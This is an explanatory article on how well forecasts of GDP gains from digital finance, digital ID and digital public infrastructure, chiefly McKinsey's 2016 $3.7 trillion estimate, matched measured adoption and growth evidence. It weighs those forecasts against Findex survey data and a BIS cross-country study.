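# How well forecasts of economic gains from digital infrastructure have predicted measured results, and what this means for AI forecasts

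## What do economic forecasts for digital programmes claim, and how can they be checked?

Many low- and middle-income countries have built digital systems for payments, identification and public services. The consultancies, trade bodies and development agencies that study or finance these systems often forecast how much the systems will add to national income. Two well-known forecasts come from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey & Company. *Digital Finance for All* (Manyika, Lund and colleagues, 2016) calculated that widespread use of digital finance could raise the gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) of all emerging economies by $3.7 trillion, or 6 percent, by 2025. In 2019 the institute estimated the value of digital identification in 2030 at about 6 percent of GDP in the average emerging economy.

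The matching percentages measure different things. The digital finance figure is extra GDP, while the digital ID figure is "economic value" equivalent to 6 percent of GDP, which is a broader measure. The benefits McKinsey lists include some 110 billion hours that people could save through online government services, but saved time adds to GDP only if people use it to produce something. Retellings tend to omit this distinction. McKinsey's own article for CNN Business, *Nearly one billion people have no form of legal ID*, describes digital ID as adding "6% growth" to an emerging economy's GDP. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, published an article headlined *Research suggests wider use of digital identification could lift GDP by up to 13%*, but its text describes value equivalent to between 3 and 13 percent of GDP in seven countries, two of them rich.

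The word "growth" is also misleading because both figures describe a one-off rise in the level of income by a given year. A 6 percent rise spread over ten years adds slightly under 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

### The programmes

Mobile money is an account on a phone that works without a bank account. The GSMA counts a service as mobile money only if people without bank accounts can use it and if it has a network of agents, outside bank branches and cash machines, who take cash in and pay it out. A bank's own app does not qualify. Storchi (2026), in *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026*, counted 347 such services in 102 countries. The $3.7 trillion figure is for digital finance, which is much broader and includes cards, online banking, credit, insurance and the payments that governments and companies make to each other. A study of mobile money therefore tests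 only part of that claim.

A digital ID is an identity record that an office or a business can check electronically, often against a fingerprint or iris scan. The World Bank's *Global Digital Public Infrastructure Program* (2026) estimates that 2.9 billion people lack one that works for online transactions. E-government means moving the state's dealings with citizens and firms online, such as tax filing, permits, purchasing and benefits.

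Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that public and private services run on. The World Bank's *Digital Public Infrastructure and Development* describes these systems as building blocks that many sectors can reuse. For example, the tax office, the banks and the health service can all rely on one government ID system. Reuse is much of the economic case for DPI, but it also makes DPI hard to value in advance, because part of the gain depends on services that nobody has built yet.

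### Four kinds of figure

An ex ante claim is a figure for a programme's economic gain, published before anyone could observe the gain. An ex post estimate is a measurement of a programme's effects, made after the programme began. Ex ante claims come in several kinds that are easy to confuse.

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, and it turns out right or wrong. For their baseline, Manyika and colleagues used growth forecasts from two economic research firms, IHS and Oxford Economics, to forecast that the GDP of emerging economies would rise from $31.3 trillion in 2014 to $61.7 trillion in 2025 under business as usual.

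The additional $3.7 trillion is a potential estimate, meaning what emerging economies could gain if they met certain conditions, with no probability given that they would. By 2025, 91 percent of adults would need a financial account, up from 55 percent. Governments would have to make and receive all payments digitally, and other payments would have to shift away from cash as fast as they had in the fastest-moving countries in McKinsey's data. Manyika and colleagues called these goals ambitious but achievable. If the conditions aren't met, the figure goes untested, so it can't be proved wrong in the way a forecast can. That makes it weak guidance for a finance minister, who needs to know how likely the conditions are before deciding how much to spend.

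A market-size figure adds up the money that passes through a system. Storchi reports that more than $2.1 trillion moved through mobile money in 2025. If a worker pays $100 into an account and sends it home, where a parent withdraws it, the deposit, transfer and withdrawal all count. The total goes up by $300 without raising anyone's income. The $2.1 trillion is therefore not comparable with the $3.7 trillion.

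A cost-benefit rate of return compares a programme's gains with its costs. The usual version, the internal rate of return, is the yearly interest rate at which the future gains, discounted back to today, equal the costs. A scheme that costs $100 million now and saves $120 million a year later returns 20 percent, and so does a scheme that costs $100,000 and saves $120,000, so a high rate is not evidence of a large effect on GDP. The rate also depends on whose gains the analyst counts. A dollar no longer stolen from the treasury is a gain to the treasury, but for the economy as a whole it is at first only a transfer.

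### The counterfactual, and how researchers find one

Forecast gains, potential estimates and rates of return all depend on a counterfactual, or what would have happened without the programme. The 2016 calculation uses a baseline of $61.7 trillion, compared with $65.5 trillion with digital finance. On these numbers, close to nine-tenths of the projected rise from 2014 would have happened without digital finance. Nobody can observe the baseline once digital finance spreads, and the forecast of it is uncertain. An error of about half a percentage point in forecast growth every year from 2014 to 2025 would change the baseline by as much as the whole gain.

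Researchers have better ways to build a comparison for a single programme. In a randomized trial, they use a lottery to choose who gets the programme, or who gets it first, so that the groups differ only by chance. In a quasi-experiment, they instead compare groups that were treated differently because of an accident of timing, place or rules. Co-Develop's *The Economics of DPI*, a compendium of research on such systems, includes examples of both. In Malawi, Giné, Goldberg and Yang ran a randomized trial in which lenders fingerprinted some loan applicants and not others, and compared how well the two groups repaid. In India, Dubey and Purnanandam compared districts that adopted digital payments heavily after 2016 with districts that adopted them less. The Indian design requires more trust from the reader, because districts that went digital quickly may have been getting richer for other reasons.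 The researchers have to argue against that possibility, which a lottery would have ruled out.

Trials often report an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect on everyone offered the programme, whether or not they used it. If researchers offer accounts to 100 women, and 40 use them and gain $10 each and the other 60 gain nothing, the intention-to-treat effect is $4. This is the right figure for judging what an offer achieves. It already reflects the 40 percent take-up, so a forecaster who multiplies it by an adoption rate counts non-use twice. Multiplying the $10 by all 100 women ignores non-use and overstates the total gain.

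### The calculation behind the figures

Most claims about digital programmes, however elaborate, have roughly the following calculation somewhere inside them:

projected gain = size of the activity affected × share that adopts × gain per unit adopted × share of that gain that is new output and not a transfer

McKinsey described its digital ID estimates in nearly these terms, but without the last factor. In its payroll fraud example, it multiplies total wages by the share of workers whose pay is tied to a digital ID and by the fraud prevented per worker. This gives the fraud prevented but not the rise in GDP, because most of the money that a fictitious employee no longer draws was already in the economy.

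Each factor can be wrong for a different reason. The size of the activity is usually the most reliable, because it often comes from published statistics, but the forecaster still has to decide how much of the activity the programme could affect.

The adoption share in a forecast should count only people who would not have adopted without the programme. Field, Pande and colleagues ran a trial in India in which a public works scheme paid women through their own bank accounts. Co-Develop reports that 90 percent of these women had accounts, compared with 43 percent of the others, so the increase attributable to the programme is 47 percentage points.

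Gain per unit is an average, and an average measured in one group often doesn't hold for another. Fingerprinting borrowers in Malawi substantially raised repayment among those most likely to default but had no effect on the rest. A forecast that applied the risky borrowers' gain to all borrowers would be far too high.

The share that is new output is the least visible of the four. It matters most for leakage, the part of public spending or revenue that does not reach its intended recipient. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied biometric checks on welfare recipients in two Indian states. Leakage fell in both, but in Andhra Pradesh the money went to the recipients and in Jharkhand it stayed with the government. Both results are transfers, which add output only through what happens next, for instance if a poor family buys fertiliser with the money or officials spend fewer hours counting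 cash. Some published figures imply a generous share of new output. According to a report by the payments company ACI, which Co-Develop cites, Brazil's instant-payment system Pix saved businesses and consumers $5.7 billion in 2021 and so helped to unlock $5.5 billion of extra output. If the savings were the only source of that output, about 96 cents of every dollar saved became new production.

In an invented example, a country with a GDP of $100 billion pays out $10 billion a year in benefits, all in cash. Planners expect to move 60 percent of the payments to phones, cut leakage by 10 cents on each dollar moved, and see a fifth of the recovered money turn into new output. The table compares these assumptions with results that are also invented.

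| | Projected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits paid out | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Share moved to phones | 60% | 30% |
| Leakage avoided per dollar moved | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Share that is new output | 20% | 20% |
| Reduction in leakage | $600 million | $150 million |
| New output | $120 million | $30 million |

A press release could truthfully give the projected gain as $600 million (0.6 percent of GDP) if it counted transfers, or $120 million (0.12 percent) if it didn't. The table also shows how errors compound. Two of the planners' numbers were double the actual values, which is not an extreme error, but the total came out at a quarter of the projection. If all four factors had reached 70 percent of their assumed values, the total would have been 24 percent of the projection.

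The formula omits gains to people who never adopt the system and the way each new user makes a payment network more useful to the others. McKinsey's 2016 model included feedback effects of this general kind, running in both directions, which simple multiplication cannot reproduce. The formula also does not subtract the cost of running the system or the harm from exclusion errors, which deny benefits to people entitled to them. Some households in the Jharkhand study lost access, according to Co-Develop's summary.

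### Three checks

A forecast's inputs are the easiest part to check. Soon after the target date, surveys and payment records can show how many people have accounts and how much money still moves in cash. The answer depends heavily on what counts as adoption. Storchi gives 2.3 billion registered mobile money accounts in 2025, of which people had used 894 million in the previous 90 days and 593 million in the previous 30. A projection that takes its adoption rate from registrations, but its gain per user from a trial of people active in the past 30 days, will be nearly four times too high for that reason alone.

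Randomized trials and quasi-experiments are the natural way to check the gain per user that a forecast assumes, and the best protection against crediting a programme with growth that would have happened anyway. But a trial covers particular people in a particular place, often those easiest to reach, and the last adopters in a country may gain less than the first. A trial can also miss what happens when everyone has the technology. If a shop with digital payments wins customers from the shop next door, a trial comparing the two shops would measure a gain that the town as a whole didn't get.

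National statistics can show whether GDP, tax revenue or employment rose by about as much as the projection implied. This check is nearly useless for small projections, because a gain of 0.12 percent of GDP can't be distinguished from an economy's ordinary fluctuations. A gain of 6 percent should be detectable, for example as faster growth in the countries that adopted most. Even then, a commodity boom can produce a total that looks right, and a recession can hide a real gain. Errors inside the formula can also partly cancel. If adoption is 50 percent higher than expected but the gain per user is half what was expected, the total is three-quarters of the projection, and a reader who looked only at the total might conclude that the forecasters had more or less understood the programme.

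### The realized share

Where the evidence allows, the realized share can summarise the comparison. It is the measured gain divided by the projected gain for the same outcome, population and date. In the invented country, it is 25 percent for both the fall in leakage ($150 million of a projected $600 million) and the gain in output ($30 million of a projected $120 million). Dividing the measured fall in leakage by the projected gain in output would give 125 percent, wrongly suggesting that the programme exceeded its forecast when it delivered only a quarter of the projected gains.

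For a potential estimate, the realized share combines two shortfalls that need to be separated. Rerunning the planners' method with the actual 30 percent adoption gives $60 million of new output, twice the measured $30 million. Lower adoption therefore halved the gain, and a smaller gain per dollar halved it again. Only the smaller gain per dollar is evidence against the planners' account of how the programme works, though anyone who presented the potential as a forecast was also wrong about adoption.

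Often the realized share can't be computed. The claim may be about GDP while the trial measured household spending or loan repayment. The claim may cover all emerging economies while the trial covered a few districts in one. Sometimes the publisher never disclosed the gain per user, so there is no forecast figure to compare with a trial result. In such cases one can only compare individual factors, such as adoption or gain per user, and leave the total unjudged. The 2016 forecast for digital finance has reached its target date, and statistics offices publish the outcome it predicts. The 2019 forecast for digital ID has four years left, and no statistics office measures "economic value", so for now only its assumptions can be checked.

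## How were the headline GDP figures for digital programmes calculated?

Manyika and colleagues published a technical appendix that shows most of the steps behind the $3.7 trillion figure. They set targets for the spread of digital finance by 2025 and converted them into money saved, loans made and hours freed in seven countries: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan. They entered these amounts into a growth model and extended its results to 152 other countries. India is the most useful case to follow because its projected gain of 11.8 percent of GDP, about $700 billion, was second only to Nigeria's as a percentage and to China's in dollars.

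### The adoption targets

The team set a target of 91 percent of adults with accounts for all seven countries, which was the average in high-income countries at the time. China was 12 percentage points below the target, India 38 and Pakistan 78. To justify the target, the team said it expected more than 90 percent of adults to have a mobile phone by 2025, and pointed to Kenya, where nearly 70 percent of adults already used mobile money. But Kenya was the outstanding success in mobile money, and its usage was still about 20 percentage points below the target.

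For payments by people and firms, they measured how quickly the digital share rose in 44 countries between 2007 and 2014. For each type of payment (between people, from people to firms, between firms and so on), they took the pace of the fastest tenth of countries and applied it to every country through 2025. This produced a digital share of between 24 and 53 percent of payments in the seven countries, four of which had started below 1 percent. The method assumes that every country matches the fastest tenth for all types of payment at once, but a country in the fastest tenth for shop payments may well have been slow to digitise payments between firms. It also assumes that countries keep up this pace for eleven years, based on only seven years of data.

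The precedents for assuming that all government payments would go digital were Brazil, where 98 percent of payments between government and individuals were digital, Mexico (90 percent) and China (85 percent). All three are much richer than Ethiopia and Pakistan, which had the same target.

### India's gain from productivity

The team divided each country's gain by source. India's looks like this:

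| Source of gain | Addition to India's GDP in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Lower costs for businesses and financial institutions | 3.1% |
| Time saved by businesses | 0.6% |
| Less leakage of government money | 1.1% |
| New physical capital from extra saving and credit | 6.8% |
| Time saved by individuals | 0.2% |
| Total | 11.8% |

The first three rows make up the 4.8 percent that the team attributed to productivity. Lower costs come to about $55 billion a year at 2014 values. The largest saving, $32 billion, would come from customers depositing and withdrawing cash through shops and mobile money agents, which cost banks less than branches and cash machines. Another $14 billion comes from cheaper accounts. A bank saves $15 on each existing account it moves from paper to digital, and spends $11 to sign up each new customer. India's processing costs rise by nearly $7 billion, because a digital payment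 costs a bank about 4 cents to process and the team put the cost of a cash payment at zero.

Many of these unit costs were measured in other countries. A shop's cost of handling cash comes from a Dutch central bank report, checked against six other European countries, Australia and the United States. The 60 percent cut in the front-office cost of issuing a loan comes from US data, with the dollar savings scaled to local wages.

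To estimate the time savings, the team assumed that branches and cash machines were spread evenly across each country's urban area and that an employee walked to the nearest one at a metre per second. They added 15 minutes for a transaction at a branch or one minute at a machine. They counted time spent at a mobile money agent as zero, arguing that businesses already visit such places for other reasons. That may be roughly right for a shopkeeper in a dense market, but it leaves out queues and agents who have run out of cash.

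The leakage calculation is the crudest of the productivity items. The leakage rates come from a 2010 McKinsey report on electronic payments in India, which put them at 14 percent for payments where the government can't properly check who qualifies and 5 percent for targeted ones. The team treated all subsidy payments to individuals in all seven countries as unchecked, and added a 5 percent loss on tax receipts. They counted the whole loss as eliminated because they had assumed that every government payment would be digital.

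This last step conflicts with their own definition of leakage, which includes money paid to people who don't qualify for the benefit. Digital payment can stop an official from pocketing cash on the way, but a transfer to an ineligible person's phone is still leakage. Finding ineligible people on the list requires eligibility checks, a separate programme with its own costs and errors.

The team also counted the recovered money as a productivity gain, reasoning that spending on infrastructure, health and education achieves more with less leakage. If the money is treated only as a transfer, India's total falls from 11.8 to 10.7 percent.

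### India's gain from investment

More than half of India's gain comes from bank lending, and the calculation starts with households that had no account. The team split households into the wealthiest 60 percent and the poorest 40 percent and estimated the average deposit among banked households in each group. They assumed that newly banked households would deposit just as much. For India:

93.6 million households × $6,498 + 78.1 million households × $2,436 = about $799 billion

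That would add 64 percent to India's existing retail deposits. The method assumes that, within each of two wealth groups, people without accounts have as much to deposit as people with accounts. But in a group as broad as the wealthiest 60 percent, the account holders are probably the richer members. This can greatly distort the estimate. In Pakistan, where only 13 percent of adults had an account, the method produces $263 billion of new deposits, equal to 108 percent of annual GDP, while existing retail deposits were $46 billion.

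The team limited how much of this money could become loans. They capped each country's total lending relative to GDP at the world average and the growth of lending at the worldwide rate of the previous ten years, and set similar limits on household loans and on lending relative to bank reserves. Under these limits, Pakistan's $263 billion of deposits led to only $23 billion of new credit, and the team forecast no new credit for China because its debt was already so high. India ended up with $689 billion, or 34 percent of its GDP, which is about a third of the $2.1 trillion in new loans projected for all emerging economies. Since India's new loans come to less than its new deposits, a cap probably set the figure there too. If so, the amount of investment depends more on how fast the rest of the world expanded its lending in the decade before 2014 than on how much unbanked Indians have saved.

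Finally, they assumed that the new loans would go to small and medium-sized firms, which would earn more on each dollar than the large companies that receive most bank credit. This assumption sets the gain per unit adopted for the investment channel, and it accounts for more of India's total than any other assumption about returns.

### The growth model

All these inputs go into McKinsey's Global Growth Model, which covers more than 100 countries with data going back to 1960. At its core is a standard equation from growth economics, here slightly condensed:

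GDP = TFP × (capital and energy)^α × (human capital)^β

Total factor productivity (TFP) is how much output a country gets from a given quantity of inputs. Human capital is employment multiplied by average years of schooling and an index of work experience. The exponents α and β add up to one, so doubling capital, energy and human capital together doubles output. For India, cheaper payments, time saved by businesses and lower leakage raise TFP. New loans raise capital, and the hours that individuals save raise human capital because they can do more work.

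A 1 percent rise in TFP raises GDP by 1 percent, while a 1 percent rise in capital and energy raises it by only α percent. Economists often put capital's exponent at about a third. With that value and a capital stock three times GDP, new loans worth 34 percent of GDP would raise capital by about 11 percent and output by 3 to 4 percent, about half of the 6.8 percent in the table. This rough estimate suggests that much of the investment gain comes from the higher returns assumed for small firms and from feedback effects in the model.

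In one of these feedback effects, more investment raises expected growth, which makes finance easier to obtain and encourages further investment. More investment also raises inflation and therefore interest rates, which discourages investment. The team tested the results with a simpler growth model. McKinsey owns the main model, and the appendix gives the equation without the estimated values of the exponents, so outsiders can examine the inputs but can't rerun the calculation.

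### From seven countries to 159

The seven countries account for about $2.1 trillion of the $3.7 trillion. The other $1.6 trillion comes from countries the team did not model. The team scored 152 countries on income per person, account ownership and access to mobile phones, and sorted them into three groups. It assigned high scorers the average percentage gain of China and Brazil, about 4.9 percent. It assigned middle scorers the average of India, Mexico and Nigeria, 9.7 percent, and low scorers the average of Ethiopia and Pakistan, about 8.5 percent.

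Because so few countries were averaged, the grouping has a large effect on the estimates. Mexico's gain was 5 percent, close to China's and Brazil's, while India's and Nigeria's were both near 12 percent. If the team had put Mexico in the top group, every country in the middle group would have been assigned a gain of 12.1 percent.

### The 95 million jobs

To estimate jobs, the team fitted a statistical relation between past GDP growth and total employment in each of the seven countries, then applied it to the projected GDP gain. In China, each 1 percent rise in GDP had gone with a 0.2 percent rise in employment, and in Pakistan with a 0.9 percent rise. The team extended these results to all emerging economies using the same grouping and got a 3.5 percent increase on a 2014 workforce of 2.7 billion, or nearly 95 million jobs.

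Past growth had many sources, including growing working-age populations. More workers produced more output, so employment and GDP rose together, and the fitted relation reflects that. But nearly two-thirds of the projected gain from digital finance comes from higher productivity, and part of that is from needing less labour. The same calculation estimates that businesses would save 25 billion hours of work a year. Higher incomes may create new jobs elsewhere, as the team argued, but a relation drawn from ordinary growth is weak evidence for how many. The 95 million figure also depends on every assumption behind the $3.7 trillion, so it isn't separate evidence for it.

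### An opportunity, not a forecast

Manyika and colleagues described their result as a "sizing of the opportunity", not a forecast. They said some countries might achieve the estimated gains before 2025 and others might take much longer. They thought the potential was probably higher than their estimate, which left out gains from better health and education, a smaller informal economy and new kinds of business.

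Other omissions make digital finance look better. The cost calculation includes opening accounts and processing payments but leaves out extending phone coverage and building ID systems, both of which the team called preconditions. The deposit calculation attributes every household that gains an account between the 2014 level and the 91 percent target to digital finance, including those that would have opened one anyway.

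### Digital ID in 2019

McKinsey built its 2019 estimate for digital ID from individual uses, and its researchers described in CNN Business how they analysed nearly 100 of them in each of seven countries. They estimated a gain equivalent to 3 percent of GDP for an advanced economy and 6 percent for an emerging one. Both figures assume high levels of use and include some value that GDP doesn't count.

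Adding up the gains from each use risks counting some of them twice, a risk that a growth model partly avoids. For instance, if an ID helps a worker get a formal job and also helps the tax office find that worker's wages, an analyst could count the same income under both uses. The sum also treats each use as if the others weren't happening, but if nearly 100 uses free up labour at once, all of that labour would need new work in the same economy.

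The 2019 figure also cannot simply be added to the 2016 one. Manyika and colleagues listed widely accepted personal IDs among the requirements for digital finance, so some of the $3.7 trillion already depends on the systems that the 2019 study valued.

### UNDP's estimate for 2030

In 2023, the United Nations Development Programme and the consultancy Dalberg Advisors estimated what countries would gain from open, shared systems beyond what closed, commercial ones would deliver. Their report, *The Human and Economic Impact of Digital Public Infrastructure*, put the gain for finance at $200 billion to $280 billion by 2030, or 1 to 1.4 percent of GDP, across 70 low- and middle-income countries. This is much lower than McKinsey's 6 percent, largely because it leaves out gains that private digital payments would bring anyway.

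UNDP chose the 70 countries from 138 by screening for internet freedom, political stability and a population of at least 5 million. It assumed that adoption would follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. It estimated how long the curve takes from systems such as India's instant-payment network UPI and Brazil's Pix. These are among the fastest-growing payment systems ever built, so the curves describe adoption when a system succeeds, and many systems never reach the fast stage.

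The formula for retail payments has two parts. The first multiplies a country's GDP by the growth in payment volume and by the extra GDP expected from each 1 percent of that growth. The second adds savings on fees and the income that households keep because they can receive help quickly in a crisis. UNDP took the figure for extra GDP from a 2013 Moody's Analytics paper that the card company Visa hosts on its website. It is 0.3 basis points, or 0.003 percent of GDP, for each 1 percent of growth, so doubling the volume of digital payments would raise GDP by 0.3 percent. The figure is for electronic payments in general, so in the first part of the formula open systems have an advantage only because they are assumed to attract more people.

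Half of the headline figure, or $100 billion to $140 billion, comes from credit to small firms. UNDP assumed that open lending systems can close about 50 percent of the gap between the credit these firms want and what they get. Its source for the 50 percent is a 2021 article in *The Economic Times*, an Indian newspaper. The article reported that OCEN, a shared system for connecting lenders and borrowers, was expected to halve India's credit gap by 2030. OCEN was still new when UNDP published its estimate, which applied this forecast for India to 70 countries.

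UNDP assumed much less leakage than McKinsey. It estimated that 3 to 5 percent of social transfers are lost to corruption and expected open systems to recover only part of that, while McKinsey put leakage at 14 percent for unchecked payments. McKinsey's definition also covers payments to ineligible people, but the gap still gives some idea of how much a modeller's choice of leakage rate matters.

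UNDP also described the finance gain as equivalent to two to three years of growth, with the 70 countries reaching a combined GDP of $19.2 trillion in 2030 instead of 2032 or 2033. This is inconsistent with the estimated gain of 1.4 percent, which an economy growing at 4 percent a year would achieve in about four months. For that gain to take two or three years, these countries would have to be growing by less than 1 percent a year.

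UNDP describes its results more accurately in the introduction than in the annex. In the introduction, it calls them "an empirical indication of their potential" and warns against reading them as a rigorous evaluation, but in the annex it calls them "rigorously grounded real-world estimates".

The table sets out where each of the four factors comes from in these three estimates.

| Factor | Manyika and colleagues, digital finance | McKinsey's 2019 digital ID study | UNDP, finance only |
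|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the activity | Mostly measured: payments, deposits, employment | Partly measured, for example total wages | GDP measured; credit gap estimated |
| Share that adopts | Assumed: 91% of adults with accounts, all government payments digital | Assumed: high use | Assumed: S-curves based on successful systems |
| Gain per unit adopted | Often measured in richer countries; removal of all leakage assumed | Estimated use by use | Payments effect taken from an older study; credit effect from a press article |
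| Share that is new output | Calculated in a growth model, with recovered leakage classed as productivity | Missing | Built into the payments effect; not shown separately for credit |

### NASSCOM's projection for India

NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, projected that DPI would reach 2.9 to 4.2 percent of India's GDP by 2030. None of the four factors can be worked out from this range. The range is also a share of GDP, not an increase in GDP. Indians who pay through UPI would otherwise pay by card, bank transfer or cash, so only UPI's advantage over those methods is a gain. Converting the range into an effect on national income would require a counterfactual, such as the one UNDP attempted. The range doesn't contradict McKinsey's much larger 11.8 percent for India, which is an increase in GDP, covers all digital finance and assumes that the country meets every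 adoption target.

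## Did digital finance spread, and raise national output, as forecast for 2025?

The $3.7 trillion gain that Manyika and colleagues forecast depended on 91 percent of adults in emerging economies having a financial account by 2025. That condition can be checked against the World Bank's Global Findex, a survey of how adults save, borrow and pay, which covered about 145,000 adults in 141 economies during 2024. The World Bank's *Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion* (2025) gives the results by country. The last column of the table divides the rise since 2014 by the rise that the 2016 calculation assumed.

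| | Adults with an account, 2014 | Assumed for 2025 | Measured in 2024 | Share of the assumed rise achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 68% | 91% | 86% | 80% |
| China | 79% | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Ethiopia | 22% | 91% | 49% | 39% |
| India | 53% | 91% | 89% | 95% |
| Mexico | 39% | 91% | 53% | 27% |
| Nigeria | 44% | 91% | 63% | 41% |
| Pakistan | 13% | 91% | 27% | 18% |
| All low- and middle-income economies | 55% | 91% | 75% | 57% |

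A country progressing steadily toward the 2025 target would have covered 91 percent of the distance by 2024. Only India did better, though China and Brazil came close. The other four countries have no realistic chance of reaching the target on time. Mexico gained 14 percentage points in ten years and would need another 38 in one year. Ethiopia's figure of 49 percent is probably too high, because interviewers could not work in areas holding about 30 percent of its people, including all of Amhara, which was then under a state of emergency.

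China and India, which have nearly half of all adults in these economies, raise the average from roughly 63 percent to 75 percent. At the other extreme, Pakistan needed to add about 7 points a year but added 1.4.

### Accounts that people use

Much of the rise in India's near-perfect score came from Jan Dhan Yojana, a government drive to open basic bank accounts, and many of the new accounts stood idle. Rediff's *35% Bank Account Holders Had Inactive Accounts* (2025) reports that, in the World Bank's 2021 figures, 35 percent of Indian account holders had an inactive account, compared with an average of 5 percent in other developing economies. By 2024 the Indian share had fallen to about 16 percent and the average elsewhere to 4 percent, according to Outlook Money's *Indian women still struggle to use financial services, says World Bank report*. Weighted by population, these shares imply that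 about 7 percent of account holders in low- and middle-income economies don't use their accounts, and that more than half of those people live in India.

An account in use is still not necessarily a digital one. Findex has several measures of use, and India looks very different on each.

| Share of adults, 2024 | Made or received a digital payment | Used an account by card or phone | Paid a merchant digitally | Saved in an account |
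|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77% | 71% | 60% | 39% |
| China | 89% | 83% | 80% | 67% |
| Ethiopia | 21% | 16% | 6% | 26% |
| India | 49% | 31% | 18% | 27% |
| Mexico | 41% | 34% | 26% | 17% |
| Nigeria | 55% | 53% | 28% | 43% |
| Pakistan | 25% | 20% | 4% | 13% |
| All low- and middle-income economies | 62% | 54% | 42% | 40% |

The first column is the broadest measure because it includes people who only receive money. A woman who receives a benefit by bank transfer and withdraws it all in cash the same day is counted. Such cases probably explain most of the gap between 49 and 31 percent in India. The second and third columns matter more for the cost savings in the 2016 calculation, since a bank or shop saves little on a customer who keeps using cash. On those measures India is behind Nigeria, which has far fewer account holders.

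Use can also grow with few new users. Brazil's central bank launched Pix in November 2020. Between the 2021 and 2024 surveys, the share of Brazilians who made or received a digital payment rose by only one point, to 77 percent. The share who paid a merchant digitally rose more, from 52 to 60 percent, because Pix gave people who already paid digitally more places to do it. In Mexico, both shares fell over the same three years.

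The last column is relevant to the forecast investment gain, which depended on large deposits from newly banked households. In 2024, 73 percent of Indian adults saved nothing in an account. Findex records how many people save but not how much, so it can't show how far off the forecast of $799 billion in new deposits was. Still, that forecast is hard to reconcile with so many adults saving nothing. The share of adults in low- and middle-income economies who save in an account did rise from 24 percent in 2021 to 40 percent in 2024, but this saving came too late to raise output much in 2025, because banks must first lend the money and firms must invest it.

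### People who pay digitally, and money that moves digitally

As its second condition, the 2016 calculation assumed that by 2025 digital methods would carry 53 percent of payment flows in Brazil, 33 percent in Mexico, 31 percent in China and 24 to 30 percent in the other four countries. A survey of adults can't be used to check these shares, because it measures numbers of people, and most of the money in an economy moves between firms.

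Suppose a shopkeeper makes twenty $1 purchases in a month and pays $200 in rent, all in cash. She then starts making the small purchases by phone. Findex now counts her as a digital payer. Digital payments make up 95 percent of her payments by number but 9 percent by value.

India seems to have followed this pattern. *Measuring the Economic Impact of India's Digital Public Infrastructure*, a paper from the Indian think tank CSEP, finds that the number of digital payments has soared, but their share of total payment value has changed little. Most payments on UPI replaced small debit card purchases, and only some replaced cash. The productivity gain was supposed to come from lower cash-handling costs, which fall very little when people switch from cards to phones.

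The amount of cash in circulation in India hasn't fallen either. This is weak evidence that cash payments haven't fallen, because people also hold notes as savings, and the amount in circulation tends to grow with prices and incomes. But it does rule out the simplest account, in which each rupee sent by phone removes a rupee of cash from circulation.

The forecast assumed that government payments would become entirely digital. The World Bank's press release *Number of Adults Using Accounts to Save Rises at Fastest Clip* (2025) reports that three-quarters of adults in developing economies who receive government payments now get them into an account. That falls short of the assumption, but by less than Mexico and Pakistan fell short of the account target.

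The estimate of a potential $3.7 trillion gain was never fully tested, because it assumed that all the conditions would be met, and nearly every country fell short on nearly every one. The remaining question is whether the adoption that did happen raised output.

### Digital payments and growth in 101 economies

*Digital payments, informality and economic growth* (Aguilar, Frost and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study of this question. It was published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The study compares the share of adults using digital payments in the 2014 Findex survey with each country's growth in GDP per person from 2014 to 2016, and the 2017 share with growth from 2017 to 2019. It stops there because the pandemic disrupted both payments and output. Measuring use before growth makes it less likely that growth caused the use.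 The study also adjusts for each country's starting income, since poorer countries tend to grow faster.

They found that a one percentage point rise in the share of adults using digital payments is associated with 0.10 percentage points more growth in GDP per person over two years, or 0.05 a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the two-year figure is about 0.02 to 0.17.

Taken literally, this effect is very large. The share of adults in developing economies who make or receive digital payments rose from 35 percent in 2014 to 62 percent in 2024. If the rise was steady, and each percentage point above the 2014 level added 0.05 percentage points to growth in every following year, GDP per person in 2024 was about 6 percent higher than if use had stayed at 35 percent. That would match the entire potential gain McKinsey estimated for 2025, a year early and with little more than half the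 rise in accounts it assumed.

There are good reasons to doubt this, because digital payment use is closely correlated with other features of richer, better-run countries. Its correlation is 0.83 with GDP per person, 0.84 with broadband and 0.81 with government effectiveness, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When Aguilar and colleagues added broadband to the calculation, the estimate fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and when they added government effectiveness instead, it fell to 0.03. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. On these estimates, the 6 percent gain would shrink to 2 or 2.5 percent, and could be zero.

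The link reappears when the effect of digital payments is allowed to vary with a country's level of development. When development is measured by fixed broadband, the estimated effect is 0.14 for a country with no subscriptions and falls to zero at about 21 subscriptions per 100 people. The researchers take this to mean that digital payments matter most where people have few other ways to pay. That is plausible and, if it holds, would support forecasts about poor countries. But two observations per country is little data for estimating how the effect varies, and when development is measured by government effectiveness, the link is significant only at a looser standard.

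The data also allow a more direct comparison. If digital payments raise growth, countries where use rose fastest between 2014 and 2017 should have grown faster, but the researchers' charts show only a weak relationship. The researchers suggest that the effect may take longer to appear. The estimate may also mostly reflect lasting differences between countries with high and low use.

To deal with this, they used the number of mobile money agents as an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts digital payments and affects growth only through them. The link with GDP remained. But agents set up where trade is brisk and customers have money, so a country with many agents may be one that was going to grow anyway.

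### Was the growth from productivity?

The forecast and the evidence differ most on productivity, which accounted for nearly two-thirds of McKinsey's projected gain. Without controls for broadband or government effectiveness, a one-percentage-point increase in digital payment use is associated with 0.05 percentage points more growth in total factor productivity over two years. When the BIS researchers control for either factor, the estimate falls slightly below zero. Letting the effect vary with either factor does not restore the positive link, and the instrumental-variable analysis shows no link to productivity.

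Aguilar and colleagues warn that productivity is hard to measure and that their method could miss a small effect. Still, they found the least support for the productivity channel, which needed it most. They did find that digital payments are associated with more borrowing from financial institutions and more account ownership. Any real effect on GDP may come from investment and extra demand, and much less from the cheaper transactions and saved hours that take up most of the 2016 appendix.

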